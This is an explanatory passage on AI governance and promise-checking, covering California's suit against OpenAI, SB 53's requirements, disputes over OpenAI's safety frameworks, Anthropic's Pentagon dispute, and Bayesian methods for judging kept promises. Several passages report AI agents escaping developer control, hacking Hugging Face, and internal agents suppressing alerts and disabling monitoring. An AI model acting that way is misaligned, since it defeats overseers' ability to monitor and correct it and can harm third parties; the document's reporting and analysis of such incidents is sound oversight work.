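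The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published only 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. That gap gives the state a good reason to ask for the full list, though it doesn't prove concealment, because the two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

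An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

The first part of that answer would be a weak defence to a deception claim. If every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, a company has even less excuse for promising constant oversight. The second part is relevant to what a court should order now, but not to whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true. All the states' allegations remain untested.

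### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, by contrast, lets companies write their own safety rules but makes those rules binding. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check what they say about it.

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarises most of the obligations, which work as follows:

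1. **Publish a framework.** A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights and governs its own use of its models.
2. **Follow it.** The developer sets the thresholds and safeguards, but breaking them is a violation of the law.
3. **Publish a report with each new model.** For large developers, the report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that the framework requires.
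4. **Report critical safety incidents** to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. **Make no materially false or misleading statements** about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The good-faith exemption applies only to misleading statements, so a developer that fails to follow its own framework because it honestly misread it can still be liable.

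A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Conduct that appears to break the published framework may therefore comply with a newer, unpublished version. Before alleging a breach, a checker should ask which version was in force at the time of the conduct, or wait for the 30 days to pass.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

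SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Ziosi. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because all of them centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, but those that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, still have to meet those duties some other way. The table compares the EU's rules for the most capable models with the California and New York laws.

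| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
| What officials see | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full framework, a detailed report on each model, and incident reports |
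| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

European officials can see much more than Californian ones, because a company has to send the EU's AI Office its reasons for considering a model safe enough to release. Most of that material stays confidential, so an outsider who wants to check a promise will usually learn more from the documents that SB 53 makes public. Someone willing to rely on a regulator will prefer the European approach. A company that operates in both places has to produce both sets of documents, and a difference between them would be well worth investigating.

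### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on its new model for writing software. In it, the company said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking ability as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but said it could not rule that out. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which cover competition puzzles, real flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network.

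The framework requires three main protections at that level: security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment if the company uses the model widely internally. OpenAI described the first two at length. For the third, it had been monitoring internal use for five months, but it reviewed the model's activity only afterwards and admitted that this fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

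#### The accusation and the answer

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed.

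Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

#### Who has the better reading?

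The framework's list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, also says the text "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for High cyber models. The "probably" suggests the wording wasn't entirely clear even to a careful reader with no stake in the dispute.

OpenAI's best argument comes from a separate table on autonomy in the same document. The table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This suggests that OpenAI did think of autonomy and misalignment safeguards together. But the table can't cancel the cybersecurity rule. The table would still have a purpose if that rule stood, because it would extend the safeguards to highly autonomous models in biology, where the framework does not otherwise require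 them.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its argument has another weakness. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. It had assumed the worst when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but when it was unsure about autonomy, it assumed that the model fell short and so did not have to apply the extra safeguards.

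Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably broke its framework but did not lie about it. It explained its interpretation in the safety report, so readers could dispute it from the start. That openness should help OpenAI defend against a charge of making misleading statements, but not against a charge of failing to follow its own rules, because a company can't change a rule by explaining on release day what it had meant.

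#### What the authorities have done

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, some experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The November suit also leaves the matter open. The front page of the complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 there, because the unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

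### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation that is easier to check. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the new law's requirements. The framework commits the company to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

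OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full model, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "Critical" rating for cyberattacks, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations.

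OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which would keep its promise to assess each model. But SB 53 also requires the report on each new model to summarise the assessments made under the framework. If a report lacks these summaries, OpenAI either left out something the law requires or broke its framework by not making the assessments. A reader can check for the summaries in a few minutes, whereas the February dispute depends on the meaning of a table and on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

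The two accusations also rely on different documents. The February accusation treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but since May OpenAI has had a separate document for that purpose. A company with two frameworks should say which one it accepts as binding, and from what date, so that it can't point to whichever is more convenient.

### The incident SB 53 did not cover

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The reason lies in how the law defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

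- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The July attack physically hurt no one, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as catastrophic. The attack could only have qualified as deception, which requires evidence about how the agents got past OpenAI's controls and how much more dangerous this showed them to be.

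Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A later discovery fits the definition better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This would be a reportable incident if the agents had used deception and the episode had materially increased catastrophic risk. The public may never learn how the state classified the episode, because the annual incident summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymous.

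California was therefore able to sue over its best-known AI incident only under older laws. Those laws apply without legislators having to list AI incidents in advance, but they don't require companies to report incidents to the state, so it gets no warning.

### What a breach costs

A company deciding whether to follow its framework may compare the likely penalty with the gain from ignoring it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of enforcement. Suppose a company could release a model a month early by skipping a required safeguard, and would make an extra $100 million by doing so. If there is a 10% chance that the state enforces SB 53 and wins the full $1 million for one violation, the expected penalty is:

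$1 million × 0.10 = $100,000

The gain is a thousand times larger. The fine would have to be $1 billion to cancel it at the same chance of enforcement. The next table applies the same invented figures to other rules. It assumes that the company has worldwide revenue of $20 billion and, in the third row, that it also made a deceptive claim to a million Californians.

| Rule | Most the company could pay | Expected cost at 10% | Chance of enforcement needed to cancel the gain |
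|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 53, plus an order to give up the profit | $101 million | $10.1 million | 99% |
| California's deception law, $2,500 per person | $2.5 billion | $250 million | 4% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue | $600 million | $60 million | 17% |

The deception figure is a theoretical maximum. Courts decide what counts as one violation and rarely impose the largest possible penalty, but the sums can still be large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each communication. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle child-safety claims by nearly every state, according to the Associated Press. A company's lawyers therefore have more reason to worry about how it describes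 its safeguards than about whether it follows the framework.

An order to give up profits, which California is seeking from OpenAI, is a weaker deterrent than it seems, because it removes the gain only when the state wins. A company that expects to escape nine times out of ten would still expect to keep most of its gains. An order to stop using a model until the safeguards are ready could be a much heavier penalty, because the company would lose the month it had gained and possibly several more.

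The total penalty also depends on the number of violations. Nolan reports that it could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. If each day without a safeguard counted as a separate violation, a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million under SB 53, well below the hypothetical gain.

This calculation leaves out some costs. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers, raise its insurance premiums and help other states sue. Some companies also accept delays that no law requires, such as OpenAI's two-week training pause. But that pause followed a public failure, when carrying on had become unusually risky, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do without public scrutiny.

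### Do binding frameworks make companies promise less?

If the law enforces only what a company writes down, the company is legally safest writing down very little. An example from xAI shows why that is tempting. In an essay that draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

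SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, the state could have built a strong case from that one number. It could have proved almost nothing against a company whose framework only promised to "consider honesty", which gives companies a reason to delete such numbers.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that companies respond this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without violating its compliance framework.

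However, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about rivals months before SB 53 became law, so companies were evidently willing to weaken their promises without legal pressure. Anthropic's compliance document also did not replace a stronger legal duty, because no such duty had existed.

OpenAI's example also suggests that a legal document can contain substantive commitments. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track, and it commits the company to specific safeguards at each tier. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did not carry out everything it promised. If OpenAI removes the tiers from the next version without an equivalent replacement, that would support the view that enforcement, or even the threat of it, makes companies promise less.

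Gallagher would stop companies from writing the standards that others judge them by. An independent nonprofit under the SEC's oversight writes the accounting rules for American companies, and a similar body could set minimum contents for safety frameworks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. He is probably right about detailed technical rules. But a minimum standard could require every framework to contain measurable thresholds and a safeguard for each one, without specifying which thresholds or safeguards to use.

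Some laws still apply to promises that a company moves into a voluntary document. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, and deception law covers what it tells customers. A company that abandons a safeguard in its voluntary policy but keeps advertising it could therefore face a penalty. If a company has both kinds of document, a checker should compare them and mark every promise that appears only in the voluntary one, because the company can withdraw those most easily.

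## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

The evidence rarely all points the same way. A company's report may describe a working safeguard, outside tests may support it, and a leaked message may contradict both. A checker can combine such evidence by estimating how often companies keep promises of this kind, then adjusting that estimate for each piece of evidence according to its strength.

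### What happened in other industries

AI companies' record is too short to base the first estimate on, but older industries have made similar promises. American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the accident at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt it. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and throughout the 1990s the association expelled no member for falling short.

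*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using toxic emissions reported by 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by toxicity and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. Some calculations showed members improving more slowly, but this result was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm.

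The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement by its members. But the comparison with non-members casts doubt on the programme's role. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but the figure comes from members' data, so it can't show whether non-members did just as well.

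Economists later studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. This may be because an accident hurts the company that has it, whereas routine emissions mostly hurt the neighbours.

The programme made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. These results are a reason not to treat a certificate as evidence of better conduct,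 though they don't prove that certification was useless.

The nuclear industry has a better record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from other companies to inspect every reactor about every two years. Chief executives hear the results in person, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. These figures came from INPO's president, and there were no uninspected American reactors for comparison. But INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants until they had fixed safety problems, which suggests that the scheme was more than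 ceremonial.

King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, and a regulator that could punish anyone who cheated. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a study by Congress's audit office, found that the regulator also kept up its own inspections and did not routinely use INPO's reports in their place. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies, and no regulator enforces most of their promises.

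None of this research measured the share of promises that companies keep, so it can't give an exact starting probability that a company kept its promise. It suggests that signing a voluntary code is very weak evidence of good conduct. For a promise that nobody checks or enforces, even odds are a reasonable start. A checker can start higher if keeping the promise also benefits the company or if a regulator can punish a breach, and lower if keeping it is expensive and nobody would notice if the company broke it. The checker should write the starting probability down before looking at the evidence.

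### How strong is each piece of evidence?

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the company keeps the promise than if it doesn't. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the promise is kept ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not

A ratio above 1 favours the company, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. To combine several pieces of evidence, the checker converts the starting probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies the odds by each ratio.

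Suppose an AI company promises that a filter checks every answer its chatbot gives to users under 18. A checker has three pieces of evidence:

- **A model card**, the report that a company publishes with a model, describes the filter as working. The checker thinks that 90% of companies that kept such a promise would write this, but so would 75% of those that didn't. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2.
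- **A blind probe.** Testers with ordinary teenage accounts ask forbidden questions, and the filter blocks them all. A working filter would pass 90% of the time, and one that was sometimes off would pass 30% of the time, so the ratio is 3.
- **An internal message**, which a former employee supplies, describes engineers turning the filter off at busy times to save computing power. Such messages seldom come to light. The checker puts the chance at 2% if the company keeps the promise and 10% if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.2.

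| Evidence | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the promise is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 | 50% |
| Model card | 1.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Blind probe | 3 | 3.6 | 78% |
| Internal message | 0.2 | 0.72 | 42% |

Most of these ratios are judgements, and the result also depends on the checker's starting estimate. With the same evidence, a checker who began at 30% would finish at 24%, and one who began at 70% would finish at 63%. Publishing such a range is more honest than publishing a single figure. The method's main benefit is that two people who disagree about the verdict can find out which number they disagree about.

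For probes, the checker can replace some of the judgement with arithmetic. If a company that kept its promise would always pass, 59 clean probes are about 21 times as likely from that company as from one whose product breaches the promise in 5% of cases, because the faulty product would pass them all only 4.8% of the time. For a product that breaches it in 1% of cases, the ratio is only 1.8. The checker therefore has to decide what breach rate matters before judging how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

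#### When the company disputes a document

The company may reply that the message is a forgery, or that it was about a different system. Suppose the checker thinks there was a 6% chance of such a misleading message turning up whatever the company did. Adding 6 points to both probabilities raises them to 8% and 16%, and their ratio from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Status of the message | Ratio | Chance that the promise is kept |
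|---|---|---|
| Server logs support it | 0.05 | 15% |
| Genuine, with no other support | 0.2 | 42% |
| Possibly forged or about another system | 0.5 | 64% |
| Proven forgery | 1 | 78% |

The whole case depends on this message, so the checker's time is better spent authenticating it than collecting more model cards.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

The multiplication works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If three newspapers report the leaked message and the checker counts each report as a separate document with a ratio of 0.2, the chance that the company kept its promise falls from 42% to 3%, although nobody has learned anything new about the filter.

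The checker should ask how much independent evidence a second source adds to the first. If another former employee remembers reading the same message, that helps show the message is genuine, but it is not a second observation of the filter being off. Evidence in a company's favour needs the same caution, because a model card, a blog post and an executive's speech may all depend on one internal test.

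### Actions that cost something

Words usually have a ratio close to 1, because a company can easily say them whether or not it means them. Actions can be stronger evidence if they require a sacrifice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper describes costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down, and distinguishes four kinds.

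| Kind | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses face or support if it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test models |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Keeps paying in the future | Letting others verify its systems year after year |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but may recover the money | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

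How much a company gives up for safety matters less to a checker than whether an insincere company would have given up the same. A large testing laboratory is weak evidence if the company needs it anyway to improve its products. A public promise ties a company's hands only if somebody will penalise the company for breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and the main consequence seems to have been criticism. CSET also warns that signals can be noisy and that companies may weigh what they give up differently from governments.

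### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected this on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He said the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and use emergency powers to force it to remove the limits.

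Hours before Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had publicly threatened to end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk. According to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, he also said the department had no interest in either use and only wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". If that was true, the two limits would not have blocked anything the military wanted to do, but they would still have let a supplier decide what the military could do. Amodei answered that the law has not caught up with AI. For instance, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

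The refusal was expensive for Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*. The Pentagon also carried out its threat to label the company a supply chain risk. In August a Californian judge called one such designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Anthropic's models and bar them from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) argued in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably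 would.

Suppose a company that meant to keep the two limits would have refused 80% of the time, and one that had adopted them for publicity would have refused 10% of the time. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that the company was sincere from 50% to 89%. Competitors' behaviour supports a high ratio. A senior official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been more willing to work with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The appeals court's reasoning also supports a high ratio, because the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to fear this from a company that didn't mean what it said.

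The refusal also brought benefits, which lower the ratio somewhat. More than 300 Google and OpenAI employees, whom Anthropic might want to hire, signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic may also have doubted that the Pentagon would carry out its threats.

Even a strong signal is evidence only about the promise it concerns. On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a safety promise that it thought would be too damaging to keep alone. Two days later, it refused the Pentagon and accepted a heavy loss to keep two limits on military use. Someone who treated the refusal as proof of Anthropic's general sincerity would have misjudged its decision on the pause commitment.

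The two limits are also narrow. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence once they are reliable enough. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei admitted he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

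That answer may be correct about the wording, but it shows how little Anthropic can see of its customers' conduct. Accounts also differ on what Anthropic told the military about particular operations. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to one. CoinGeek's *Anthropic resists US military pressure to remove AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, reports that an unnamed official said Anthropic had "expressed concern" about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic only asked how the military had used its model.

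Anthropic therefore kept its promise not to remove the two limits from its contracts. Nobody outside the military can tell whether the military has respected them.

### Five verdicts

A percentage helps investigators decide what to look into next, but readers need a clear finding on each promise. Five verdicts cover most cases.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The promise applied and the company did what it said | OpenAI's foundation appointed a separate director before its deadline |
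| Openly broken | The company fell short and said so before outsiders exposed it | Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and recorded this in its policy's history |
| Silently broken | The company fell short and did not say so | Mistral and Z.ai published no safety framework by the agreed date, assuming that neither announced the failure |
| Vacuous | The promise required nothing of this company | Palantir had no flagship image or audio generator to watermark |
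| Cannot tell | The evidence fits both a kept and a broken promise | OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, as long as its accounts stay private |

The checker should first rule out "vacuous", because the calculation assumes that the promise applies. For the other verdicts, the checker should set limits in advance, such as "kept" above 90%, "broken" below 10% and "cannot tell" in between. The company with the chatbot filter, at 42%, gets "cannot tell", which is the right verdict when the case depends on one unauthenticated message.

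A withdrawn promise needs a verdict on whether the company kept it while it was in force, and a separate entry for when and how the company withdrew it. If the company promised to do something for a fixed period and stopped early, it broke the promise, even if it announced the change openly.

### When a broken promise is safety washing

A broken promise is not yet safety washing, since the cause may be an honest failure or another of its innocent look-alikes. Before making the accusation against a named company, a checker should be able to show three more things:

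1. **Knowledge.** Somebody responsible for the claim knew that it was untrue, or had received a clear warning and ignored it.
2. **Benefit.** The claim helped the company, for example by winning a customer or holding off a new rule.
3. **A misleading statement.** After learning of the problem, the company said something specific that a reasonable reader would take to mean that it was keeping its promise.

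A verdict of safety washing doesn't require proof of a motive, but it does require dates that show what the company knew when it made the claim. Suppose logs prove that the filter was off at busy times and that an engineer told the head of safety on 3 March. On 20 April the head of safety approved a statement on the company's website that "every answer is filtered", and in May a group of schools bought the product. The verdict here is safety washing. If the engineer's warning had arrived on 25 April, the statement would have been an honest mistake when the company published it, and the question would be how quickly the company corrected it.

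Knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove, because the engineer who turns off a filter is seldom the person who writes the advertisements. Internal records or testimony may be the only evidence. Sometimes it is harder to prove that the statement was misleading. When Meta advertised a leaderboard score for a special version of Llama 4, it knew that this version differed from the one people could download, and it gained from the publicity. The remaining dispute is whether the word "experimental" was enough warning.

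This test is stricter than the one in American consumer law, where officials don't have to prove that the company knew its claim was false. A higher standard is reasonable for private checkers because they can't force anyone to hand over documents, and no judge reviews their accusations before publication.

### How checking can go wrong

Companies that are scored learn what raises their score. INPO itself objected when the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, began using measures of plant performance to compare plants and put pressure on their operators. It wrote that operators had meant the measures to help their own managers monitor progress and to encourage healthy competition. The NRC defended its role, but its reply shows that the dispute also concerned the practices or attitudes that might develop among plant staff. For example, if a regulator ranks plants by how rarely they shut down,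 staff who see a warning light have a reason to delay a shutdown.

The same can happen with AI scorecards. If a company gets a point for having a whistleblowing policy, it can publish one and discourage anyone from using it. Checkers can make this harder by changing some of their questions every year, but then they can't compare one year's scores with the next. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators in its latest index from the previous edition, so it can track progress, but companies can also predict what it is likely to score. A good compromise is to keep the questions stable, keep the probes secret until after the test, and investigate a few randomly chosen points in depth.

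Checking can also make companies disclose less. Suppose a scorecard deducts 10 points for a breach that a company reports itself and 20 for one that outsiders discover. If outsiders discover 30% of hidden breaches, a company that hides one loses 6 points on average, so it scores better by keeping quiet. Reporting would give the better score only if the penalty for a discovered breach were more than 33 points, or the penalty for a reported one less than 6. Separate verdicts for openly and silently broken promises are of little use if the scorecard then treats them almost alike.

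**False accusations** are more common than a checker's accuracy suggests. Suppose companies have silently broken 20 out of 100 promises. A method that catches 90% of the broken promises and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce 18 correct accusations and eight false ones, so nearly a third of the accusations will be wrong. A false accusation harms the company and makes the next true one easier to dismiss. Companies also learn that keeping a promise will not protect them. A checker who makes a false accusation should publish the correction as prominently as the accusation.

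### The company's reply

The checker should give the company a chance to reply after reaching a provisional verdict and before publishing it. The company needs to see the wording of the promise, the evidence and the reasoning. If some of the evidence came from an insider, the checker may have to describe it instead of handing it over, because the layout of a message or its list of recipients could identify the source.

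The checker then weighs the reply like any other evidence. A bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because companies deny breaking a promise as readily when they have broken it as when they haven't. A specific claim that an outsider can check carries more weight. The checker should publish the reply alongside the verdict and say what the reply changed, but the company should have no veto.

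Suppose the company with the chatbot filter proves to an outside engineer that the leaked message was about a test system that no customer used. The message no longer counts against the company, and the chance that it kept its promise returns to 78%, so the verdict is still "cannot tell". The checker then runs a second set of probes from new accounts, this time during the busy hours mentioned in the message. If the filter blocks everything again and this result also has a ratio of 3, the chance rises to 92%, and the checker can publish the verdict "kept".
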